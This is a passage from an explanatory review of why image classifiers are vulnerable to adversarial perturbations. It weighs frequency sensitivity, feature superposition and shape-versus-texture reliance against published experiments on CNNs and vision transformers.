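A different experiment tested which frequencies in finished adversarial images reduce accuracy. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a severe low-pass filter to adversarial images and then relaxed it step by step. At each step, they measured accuracy on the filtered adversarial images and on the original images after the same filtering.

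When the filter kept only low frequencies, four CNNs on CIFAR-10 classified adversarial and ordinary images with almost the same accuracy. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on ordinary images kept rising, but accuracy on adversarial images rose to around 40% and then fell to 0.0%. This happened because each added frequency restored both real detail and part of the perturbation. The detail helped the network more at first, but the perturbation eventually outweighed it.

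A low-pass filter also removes information that the network relies on, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test that avoided this problem. They combined the low frequencies of the adversarial image with the remaining frequencies of the original. As they raised the cutoff between the two, accuracy fell gradually from its normal level to zero. In a standard ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies caused most of the drop.

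The same rise and fall appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and with four attacks. For transformers, accuracy on adversarial images started to fall at lower frequencies, and the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary images was already 10 to 20 percentage points when only low frequencies remained.

In ordinary attacks on these CNNs, the high-frequency part of the perturbation causes the errors. But these attacks could use the whole spectrum, and the attacker didn't prepare for a filter. The experiment shows which frequencies PGD relies on when nothing restricts it, while the band-limited attacks show that it can often succeed at other frequencies.

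### Three features in two dimensions

If the weakness is general, its cause can't depend on frequency. The size of the input is one candidate, since many small changes can add up to a large one. Much recent work instead concerns superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is any property the network represents by a direction in a layer's activations, such as "has fur" or "has wheels".

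Suppose a layer has only two units but must record how strongly a picture shows each of three things, a cat, a dog and a truck. The network can give each one an arrow of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), truck = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow. Any two of these arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so

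cat reading = cat − 0.5 × dog − 0.5 × truck.

If a picture shows only a cat, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the result is exactly right. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most pictures.

An attacker can bring several features into play at once. Suppose the network detects a cat whenever the cat reading is above 0.5, and that a picture has a cat strength of 0.8. In a layer with three units and perpendicular arrows, the attacker would have to lower the cat strength by 0.3. In the two-unit layer, it is enough to lower the cat strength by 0.15 and raise the dog and truck strengths by 0.15 each:

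0.65 − 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5.

The largest change to any one feature is only half as big. The effect grows quickly with more features. If 100 arrows are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, a typical pair has a dot product of about 0.2 or −0.2. An attacker who changes every feature by ε, with the right signs, can shift one reading by about 21ε instead of ε.

None of this involves spatial frequency. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition also explains why perturbations look like noise. The attacker combines the pixel patterns of many features whose only connection is that their directions overlap with the target's, and a sum of unrelated patterns has no recognisable form. The sum would be mostly fine-grained only if the patterns themselves covered the whole frequency spectrum, which the argument assumes.

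### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model compresses 100 features into 20 units and is trained to recover them. Researchers know every feature in such a model and can measure superposition exactly, as the number of features represented per dimension. They can also control superposition by changing how often features appear, because the model stores more features when each one appears less often.

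They trained 30 models with different levels of sparsity and attacked each with an L2 budget equal to 10% of the average input's length. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the reverse test, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the pair they compared most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one.

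Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the best attack should look like. Their toy classifier receives several pieces of evidence for each class, passes them through a narrow layer and chooses the class with the most evidence. If *w*ⱼ is the direction of the correct class and *w*ₖ that of the wrong one, the best L2 perturbation changes the evidence for any class *i* in proportion to

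*w*ᵢ · (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ).

A third class therefore affects the choice between two competing classes if its direction is closer to one than to the other. In the example with three arrows, the truck feature lowers the cat and dog readings equally, so it can't change which is higher, though it could in a less symmetrical arrangement.

Perturbations found by PGD closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples, and a perturbation could change the network's answer only by changing which class actually had the most evidence.

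The toy classifier also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, which raised the transfer rate to 98%.

### What the image experiments add

Gorton and Lewis then examined four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Because the features in such a network can't be counted directly, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. A sparse autoencoder should make larger errors if the layer stores many overlapping features.

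The more robust networks had smaller errors at the same number of active features. In another test, PGD raised the average number of autoencoder features active in the last stage of a network from 126 on ordinary pictures to 351. FGSM, the weaker one-step attack, raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that a strong attack works through many features at once, but it would also fit other explanations, since any perturbation that pushes activations into unusual combinations might need more features to describe it.

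In the experiment on real networks, the researchers changed robustness and observed a sign of superposition, but they had no way to change superposition and observe robustness. They acknowledged that they could not say how much of the vulnerability results from superposition. Arora et al. (2026) add in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the autoencoder measure has untested confounds, which limits what it shows about the number of features or their interference.

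It is also plausible that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing fragile features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the same kind of toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, to stand for robust and non-robust features. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

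The test made that outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the average perturbation budget was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could have, so keeping the weak features was almost useless under attack. Elimadi did not test the explanation on real images, but it shows how the first and third views could both be partly right. A network might be vulnerable because it stores many fragile patterns, and also because storing them makes its features overlap.

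Stevinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention on images by putting a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers and varying its width. For each attack, they compared the perturbation's push towards each uninvolved class with the push predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the ten classes had to share 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

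Overlap between classes therefore shapes attacks on image classifiers that have very few dimensions. But a CIFAR-10 network with two dimensions is an unusual classifier, with an accuracy of only 58.7% compared with 89.3% at full width. Arora et al. note that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. If overlap between class directions were the main cause of the weakness, giving each class its own dimension should have made the network much harder to fool. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter, but the experiment did not control it.

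Stevinson and colleagues reasonably conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. For natural photographs, their work and that of Gorton and Lewis make it credible that superposition contributes to the vulnerability, but how much it contributes is unknown.

### The case that frequency matters

Those who think frequency is causal can point to the rise towards high frequencies in the perturbations that Shao and colleagues computed for ImageNet CNNs. The result was similar at three L-infinity budgets, with FGSM and with L2 attacks. The L2 result matters because L2 attacks don't use the sign step, which itself adds high frequencies.

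Maiya and colleagues found that lower frequencies mattered more on ImageNet. They looked at each wave separately, whereas Shao and colleagues added up all the waves of similar frequency, so the two findings can both be true. Suppose a typical wave of 20 cycles per image has twice the power of one of 80 cycles. There are four times as many waves near 80 cycles as near 20, so together they still have twice the total power. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which also compared individual waves, likewise found less high-frequency energy in perturbations for an ImageNet transformer than for its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

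Differences between networks are better evidence for a causal role, since the number of waves is the same for all of them. Among the networks that Shao and colleagues studied, robustness tended to be lower when a larger share of the perturbations' power lay between 56 and 112 cycles (rank correlation −0.81). It tended to be higher when a larger share lay between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98), the band that people use to recognise objects, or below 3.5 cycles (0.87).

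More power between 7 and 14 cycles went with less robustness (−0.67), so the pattern was not a simple contrast between coarse and fine. Most of these networks had also learned to match recordings from the human visual cortex, and this training may have changed much besides their use of frequencies.

Results from some band-limited attacks also support the causal reading. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that attacks restricted to low frequencies were inefficient against CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and that the model was most sensitive at middle to high frequencies. Sharma and colleagues' undefended network was likewise easier to fool when the attack could use the whole spectrum.

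Zhang and colleagues proposed a reason why fine detail might have such influence. A network given only low frequencies assigned pictures of several kinds of spider to the same class, then classified them correctly as the researchers added higher frequencies. When coarse and fine evidence disagreed, the network usually followed the fine evidence. They found that attacks often left the coarse evidence intact, but the network still gave the wrong answer because the corrupted fine evidence outweighed it.

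If this result is typical, high frequencies contribute to the weakness and don't just describe whatever perturbation the attacker happens to find. But weakening them wouldn't necessarily make a network safe, because the attacks on low frequencies also disturbed the fine evidence.

### A finding that would separate the two readings

The decisive experiment would compare two networks that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs and differ only in their gain at high frequencies. An adaptive attack that can use any frequency would find the smallest L2 perturbation that fools each one. If high-frequency sensitivity causes the vulnerability, the network with the lower gain should need a much larger perturbation. If the weakness is general, the attack should shift to coarser patterns and succeed with a perturbation of almost the same size.

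The size of the smallest perturbation that fools each network matters more than the success rate at a fixed budget, because a large enough budget can fool both networks on every picture. The filtered CIFAR-10 networks of Bernhard and colleagues and the low-frequency networks of Shao and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Both were slightly more robust. Steering networks towards the human band did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so. These results favour the view that the weakness is general and that high frequencies add something to it, although changing the training pictures alters more than a network's gain.

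Superposition needs a separate test, in which researchers reduce the overlap between features throughout an image classifier without changing its accuracy or its sensitivity to each frequency. If the smallest successful perturbation then grew in every frequency band, that result would directly support the general explanation. Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing the overlap in this way in a real network.

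## The view that recognising objects by shape protects a classifier

The fourth view starts from the fact that small perturbations at many frequencies can fool a classifier but leave the outline of an object almost unchanged. They do not fool people, who classify objects mostly by shape, but they do fool ordinary CNNs, which rely on shape much less. Fur and other fine surface detail have low contrast, so a small perturbation can change them, whereas turning a cat's outline into a dog's would take large changes to many pixels. If CNNs fail because they rely on the part of a picture that is easiest to change, a CNN that relied on shape should resist these perturbations as people do.

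*ShapePuri* (2026), which describes a defence that adds explicit shape information to attacked images, still uses this argument. It holds that standard networks favour local texture and high-frequency appearance, and that attacks exploit these features. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* called shape the key to robust models, and illustrated this with a panda whose edge map, drawn by the Canny detector, hardly changed under small perturbations from four attacks. But those attacks targeted a ResNet-152 and did not try to alter the edges. A fair test has to make a network rely more on shape and then attack that network directly.

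### Training on repainted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues, the usual source for the claim that shape makes networks robust, did not run an adversarial attack. Their paper's title says that increasing shape bias improves robustness, but the distortions that their shape-trained ResNet-50 handled well, such as random noise, lower contrast and scrambled phase, were not designed to fool the network.

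They also report results on ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions that includes noise, blur, weather effects and compression. The table gives error scores for three ResNet-50 networks, and lower scores are better.

| Corruption | Ordinary pictures | Repainted pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |
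| Average of all 15 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |

Training only on repainted pictures encouraged the use of shape most strongly, yet that network's average was slightly worse than the ordinary network's. It did better on noise but worse on blur and compression. Training on both kinds of picture clearly improved the average. It also kept accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures at 74.6%, compared with 60.2% for training on repainted pictures alone and 76.1% for ordinary ones alone.

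Even a large gain in robustness to random noise would be weak evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations, which change the score much more than random noise of the same size. A network could become several times more tolerant of noise and still fail against PGD at the usual budgets.

### Classifiers that receive only edges

A more direct way to make a network use shape is to remove everything else from its input. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces two systems that do this. EdgeNetRob turns a picture into an edge map and trains an ordinary classifier on the map. EdgeGANRob adds a generative network that fills the edge map with generated colour and texture before classification.

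They argued that an attacker with a small budget per pixel would struggle to make a particular edge appear or disappear. This turned out to depend on the edge detector. They compared three detectors on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 25/255. The attacks were adaptive and went through the whole system, including the detector. Canny makes yes-or-no decisions that have no useful gradient, so the attack replaced them with a smooth approximation.

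| Edge detector | Unperturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| RCF, a CNN | 90.2% | 0.2% |
| Canny | 88.3% | 40.0% |
| Robust Canny | 87.0% | 76.8% |

All three classifiers use only edges and have similar accuracy on unperturbed pictures, but their robust accuracy ranges from almost zero to 77%. So using shape can't be what protects the third classifier. Its robustness comes from how its detector measures edges.

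Robust Canny first blurs the picture and computes how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel. It then sets every slope below a threshold to zero, which ordinary Canny doesn't do at this stage. Finally, it thins the lines and keeps the strong edges, along with any weak ones connected to them.

Suppose, in a simplified example, that a detector reports an edge wherever two neighbouring pixels differ by more than 20 grey levels, and that the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8. By raising one pixel and lowering the other, the attacker can change the difference between them by up to 16. The threshold therefore prevents false edges where the difference is below 4, and edges where the difference is above 36 can't be removed. Between those values, the attacker can create or remove an edge. A photograph of a cat on a sofa has many differences in that range, along soft shadows, folds and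 fur, while a picture of a white shirt on a black background has few.

The results on other datasets fit this pattern. The table compares EdgeNetRob with adversarial training under 10 and 40 steps of PGD. Sun and colleagues used Robust Canny for the clothing images and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. For the last three datasets, they combined it with edges from a small CNN, because Robust Canny alone lost too much detail.

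| Pictures and budget | EdgeNetRob, unperturbed | 10 steps | 40 steps | Adversarial training, unperturbed | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 25/255 | 87.0% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| CelebA, 8/255 | 94.5% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 92.8% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.2% | 45.3% | 33.1% | 76.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4/255 | 48.2% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 48.1% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
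| ImageNet, 4/255 | 64.1% | 31.2% | 22.7% | 55.5% | 30.5% | 30.2% |

These are real gains over ordinary networks, which scored below 1% under the 40-step attack on every dataset. On clothes and faces, the edge-based classifiers did slightly better than adversarially trained ones. They did worse on the three more varied photo datasets, though EdgeNetRob kept much more accuracy than adversarial training did on unperturbed ImageNet pictures.

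The last figures for EdgeNetRob may also be too high. On ImageNet, increasing the attack from 10 to 40 steps lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points, but lowered the adversarially trained network's by only 0.3. This suggests that the attack on EdgeNetRob was still improving, so a longer or better search would probably lower its accuracy further. Sun and colleagues also ran an attack that needs no gradient, and the edge systems withstood it better than adversarially trained networks did. This is some reassurance, though such attacks are generally weaker than a good gradient attack.

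The trade-off is clearest on CIFAR-10, where an attacker could change the edges that carried enough detail to classify well. Edges from the small CNN alone gave 87.1% accuracy on unperturbed pictures and 0.8% under attack, while Robust Canny alone gave 67.9% and 36.3%.

EdgeGANRob's classifier receives texture generated entirely from the edge map, so it does not need to rely on shape. Yet on faces it reached 84.6% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the classifier that received only edges. An attacker can affect the generated texture only by changing the edges. A narrow, coarse filter in front of the classifier protects both systems, whichever cue the classifier uses.

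### A training schedule modelled on infant vision

Edge systems discard information permanently, whereas a newer approach restricts it only during early training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Babies' vision is blurred, faint and weak in colour, and it sharpens over years, while a network receives sharp pictures from the start of training. The researchers therefore collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to them, and degraded the training pictures to match. They call the schedule a developmental visual diet, or DVD.

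Each pass through the training data stands for a fixed number of months. In the main version, DVD-B, each pass stands for two months, so the schedule reaches age 25 after 150 passes. At age *t*, the program changes each picture in three ways.

It blurs the picture with a Gaussian filter of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · *w* / (100 · *x*),

where *w* is the picture's width in pixels and *x* is visual acuity as a fraction. Someone with an acuity of 20/600 has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal vision sees from 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, this acuity gives a σ of about 9 pixels, which leaves 60% of a wave of 4 cycles per image and almost nothing of one of 15 cycles. Normal acuity gives a σ of 0.3 pixels, which makes little difference.

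It also removes faint waves. The program computes the Fourier transform, finds the power of the strongest component, *P*max, and deletes every component that falls below the threshold

*T*ₜ = *P*max · β · (1 − *C*ₜ) / max(|*t*/λ|, 1).

*C*ₜ is human contrast sensitivity at age *t*, scaled from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ is the age in months after which the threshold falls faster. DVD-B uses β = 0.0001 and λ = 150. If *C*ₜ is close to zero at birth, the program deletes any component with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest component's power, or about 1% of its amplitude. If *C*ₜ had risen to 0.8 by 100 months, the threshold would be a fifth of its value at birth. When *C*ₜ reaches 1, the program deletes nothing.

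Finally, it mixes the colour picture with a grey copy:

*I*ₜ = (1 − *S*ₜ) · *I*grey + *S*ₜ · *I*colour,

where *S*ₜ is colour sensitivity and also rises from 0 to 1. All tests use ordinary, sharp pictures.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks this way on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. DVD-B had a shape bias of 0.83, but its accuracy was 4.3 points lower than the ordinary network's. DVD-S, which had a longer simulated infancy, reached a shape bias of 0.90, the same as four-year-old children. DVD-P, which had a shorter one, reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0%. The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other designs, including transformers.

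The most surprising result is how little blur contributed, since most earlier work in this line had relied on it. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 0.41, and blur with the colour schedule gave 0.44. The contrast threshold alone gave 0.73, against 0.85 for all three together in the same experiment. Shape bias was also lower when the researchers shuffled the degradations in time, so that the network received the same kinds of picture in random order.

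Unlike blur, the contrast threshold has no fixed frequency limit. It keeps the strong high-frequency waves that form a sharp, high-contrast contour, and deletes weak low-frequency ones, such as those from a slight unevenness in a wall. Since photographs have little contrast at high frequencies, most of what it deletes is still fine grain. The schedule might help against attacks because a network that never receives faint patterns early in training doesn't then need to develop the high gain that attackers exploit. This is a guess, since Lu and colleagues didn't measure gain at each frequency, but it would explain the result without appealing to shape.

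### How strong the attacks were

Under PGD at the strongest setting, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 11%, while DVD-B kept 39%. Under FGSM the figures were 17% and 40%. All four figures are averages over three training runs, and contrast was again the component that helped most. DVD changes only the training and puts no filter in front of the finished network. PGD can therefore use the true gradient, so the doubts about edge detectors don't apply.

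The strongest setting, however, was an ε of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a quarter of a grey level, about a sixteenth of the common ImageNet limit of 4/255, and too small for an ordinary image file to store. DVD-B classified about 59% of unperturbed ecoset pictures correctly. If the attack used similar pictures, a change this small removed about a third of the model's correct answers.

At a budget of a quarter of a grey level, a moderate improvement can look large. A network fooled only by perturbations three or four times the usual size would do far better than an ordinary one at this budget, but could still fail on nearly every picture at one or two grey levels. The result shows that DVD training makes a network less sensitive, but not that the network has the kind of resistance people have. The paper includes no test of DVD against PGD at one grey level or more.

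The paper also reports that DVD improves robustness to "black-box attacks", a term it uses for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The term normally refers to attacks in which someone without access to the network's weights searches for a perturbation by sending it pictures and using its outputs. DVD-B was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary network under the strongest Gaussian and uniform noise, and about three times as accurate under salt-and-pepper noise. These gains are useful, but they are of the same kind as those of Geirhos and colleagues, because random noise involves no search for a weakness.

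Lu and colleagues also compared DVD with adversarial training, using networks trained on PGD examples with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against gradient-based attacks but worse than DVD-B under random noise, and DVD-B had about twice their accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. DVD also did as well or better on most natural degradations, apart from JPEG compression, gave a higher shape bias, and needed less than a quarter of the training time. Lu and colleagues conclude that DVD is a competitive alternative to adversarial training. That may well be true for natural degradations such as rain, but DVD's advantage in robustness came entirely from tests in which no adversary computed the perturbations.

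### What the cue-conflict test measures

So far "shape-based" has mostly meant a high score on the cue-conflict test. Two recent papers argue that this score is a poor measure of which cues a network uses.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the original experiment. First, the "texture" in a cue-conflict image also carries colour and pieces of contour, so a network that seems to follow texture may be using those instead. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image has more texture than shape to count. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each class's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape. This third fault is probably minor, because when Geirhos and colleagues told people in a control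 experiment to ignore shape and choose the texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

Kim and colleagues tested how cleanly cue-conflict images separate shape from texture. They compared how well networks recognised each class from the shape in these images with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and from edge drawings. Shape recognition in the cue-conflict images correlated with performance on the edge drawings but not on the silhouettes. Recognition from the supposed texture cue was also related to performance on pure shape. A high shape score may therefore reflect a good response to edges, with little use of the overall form.

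Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a network has become worse at identifying texture, without any improvement at shape. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, the same as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The usual scoring also limits the answers to a few classes. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't on the list, the answer is scored as "cat". With all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed, the average CNN identified the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

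REFINED-BIAS, a replacement for the cue-conflict test, presents shape and texture in separate pictures, 6,000 in all, and lets the network choose among all classes. It measures sensitivity to shape as the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct class in the network's list of answers, and does the same for texture. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture, with a texture score of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test.

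The two tests' results differ most for adversarially trained networks. Twelve of these networks had a significantly higher shape preference than an ordinary network on cue-conflict images but not on REFINED-BIAS, and they were no more sensitive to either cue. If that is right, adversarially trained networks may not be especially shape-based, though they are a standard example of robust, shape-based networks. The result calls for some caution because Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to leave shape preference unchanged, and they counted the match with that expectation as evidence that their test works. Their shape images also come from a few classes with distinctive forms, such as clocks and hourglasses.

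### Taking shape or texture away

Another way to find out which cues a network needs is to remove one and measure how much accuracy is left. Burgert and colleagues tested a range of networks and 20 people this way, using 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 classes. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the patches, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. The people answered by choosing written class names instead of icons. The table shows the share of normal accuracy that remained.

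| | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| CLIP transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

On these figures, the older ResNet-50 depended heavily on local shape and much less on texture. The same design kept 62% when trained with a modern recipe that used stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, so the weakness was not a fixed property of CNNs. Much of the literature on texture bias therefore describes networks that were already dated by 2025.

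But a network might lose more accuracy after the shuffle simply because the shuffle destroys more of the shape than the filter does of the texture. In a check with nearly the same filter setting, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape.

In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed a ratio *J*, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The damage from a distortion is then

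SDI = 1 − *J*distorted / *J*clean.

If the ratio falls from 4 to 3, for example, the semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.25. They used Gaussian blur to remove texture and smooth warping to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared accuracy at equal SDI. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. This contradicts the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues and supports the older claim that CNNs rely more on texture.

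Jiang and colleagues also changed the distortions, so calibration alone doesn't explain the reversal. Gaussian blur weakens thin contours along with texture, whereas a bilateral filter preserves edges. On one measure of contour strength and direction, where an unaltered picture scores 1, pictures scored 0.57 after a typical blur and about 0.86 after the bilateral filter used in the earlier study. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore be due to missing contours. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the distortions, networks and features they used.

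The two studies differ on what to call the information that CNNs need, but they agree fairly well on its spatial scale. Accuracy drops when small structures, whether patches of fur or pieces of an ear, disappear or are broken up.

### Why local shape leaves a network exposed

In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 3-by-3 grid has patches about 75 pixels across, and a 6-by-6 grid has patches about 37 pixels across. The standard ResNet-50 could still classify pictures after the larger patches were shuffled, but failed with the smaller ones. Most of the features it used therefore seem to fit in the larger patches but not the smaller ones, which makes them about the size of a cat's ear or a car's wheel. These sizes are approximate because shuffling also adds false edges where patches meet.

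Training on repainted pictures doesn't force a network to use more than such parts. Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches and cannot relate distant ones. With patches 9 pixels wide, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for only 10% of repainted pictures, so repainting had removed nearly all the useful texture. With patches 33 pixels wide, the figure rose to 49%, compared with 79% for the full network. Much of the "shape" in repainted pictures is therefore present in small fragments of contour.

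IllusionBench tests global shape more directly. Its pictures are natural scenes whose overall layout forms a familiar outline, such as houses and streets arranged in the shape of a cat. No single part looks like a cat, but people see the shape easily. Lu and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 9% of the shapes, one trained on repainted pictures recognised 14% despite its high shape bias, and DVD-S recognised 36%. This is the best evidence that the developmental schedule teaches a network to make some use of overall form, although DVD-S still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes.

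A network that relies on parts is easier to attack, for two reasons. The first is that fine details have less contrast than the overall shape. The cat's body appears at about 4 cycles per image, while the details that distinguish its ear from a fox's, such as the sharpness of the tip and the line of fur along the edge, might lie around 40. With the amplitudes in the earlier 1/*f* example, the attacker needs 50 grey levels to reverse the body but only 5 to reverse the detail of the ear.

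The second reason is that a part can appear anywhere. A CNN applies the same filters at every position, so if a few ear-like fragments are enough for "fox", the attacker can look for the places where a false ear needs the smallest change to the image, including the sofa. A network that required the ears to sit on top of a head, and the head to join a body, would ignore false ears in most of those places. The attacker would have to change several parts consistently, which uses more of the allowed perturbation.

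It is less certain whether people resist adversarial perturbations for this reason. They kept 97% of their accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle broke up the global shape, so they don't need the correct arrangement to name an object. They also did much better than the standard ResNet-50 on small fragments. Their advantage may come from having several good sources of evidence at once, of which shape is only the most obvious.

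Recognising objects by global shape would not be enough to protect a classifier. A network can detect overall form from broad areas of light and dark or from faint edges, and faint edges are much easier to corrupt. IllusionBench can't show which cue a network uses, because it contains no perturbed images.

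## Does a preference for shape or low frequencies cause robustness?

Adversarial training makes a network more robust, and it usually also raises the network's shape bias and makes it rely more on low frequencies. People, who are hard to fool, also rely on shape. These facts are equally consistent with three explanations: a preference for shape or low frequencies produces robustness, training for robustness changes the preferences as a side effect, or something else about a network produces both.

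Comparing trained networks shows only whether a preference for shape or low frequencies occurs together with robustness, not whether it causes it. Researchers can learn more by changing the preference directly, keeping as much else as possible the same, and then attacking the network. The comparisons give some support to the idea that the preference causes robustness, but most of these interventions are evidence against it.

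### Forty-eight networks with the same design

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 networks trained on ImageNet. All were ResNet-50s, because architecture also affects robustness, and they differed only in how they were trained. The training methods included the original recipe, adversarial training with many perturbation budgets, training on repainted images, and various distortions of the training images.

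They measured shape bias with the usual cue-conflict images. To give each network a low-frequency score, they removed all frequencies above a cutoff from the test images, divided the network's accuracy on these filtered images by its normal accuracy, and averaged the result over four cutoffs, at about 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles per image. A score of 0.63 means that a network keeps 63% of its normal accuracy on average.

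The attack was 40 steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of half a grey level. The budget was this small because networks without adversarial training fail almost completely at larger ones. Each step was four times the budget, so the search could only switch pixel values between the two ends of their allowed range. Smaller steps might have lowered some of the scores.

The table shows eight of the networks, with numbers from the appendix to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. DeepAugment and AugMix are methods that distort training images in many ways.

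| Training | Shape bias | Low-frequency score | Unperturbed | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.63 | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Repainted pictures only | 0.81 | 0.56 | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| Repainted and ordinary pictures | 0.35 | 0.63 | 74.6% | 22.5% |
| The same, then ordinary pictures only | 0.20 | 0.64 | 76.7% | 21.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 0.84 | 75.8% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 75.8% | 40.1% |
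| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 1/255 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 72.0% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 54.5% | 52.6% |

The network trained only on repainted pictures had the highest shape bias of all 48 and the lowest accuracy under attack, partly because it was not trained on ordinary photographs. But it also kept a smaller share of its normal accuracy under attack than the ordinary network did, 20% compared with 24%. So a high shape bias is not enough to protect a network, even against changes of half a grey level. Its low-frequency score was also lower than the ordinary network's, which is consistent with the suspicion of Geirhos and colleagues that it relies on sharp edges.

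Training on repainted and ordinary pictures together raised accuracy under attack by about 4 points. Further training on ordinary pictures returned shape bias to its usual level, but about 70% of the gain remained. If the extra shape bias had caused the gain, the gain should have disappeared with it. However, each result comes from a single network, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

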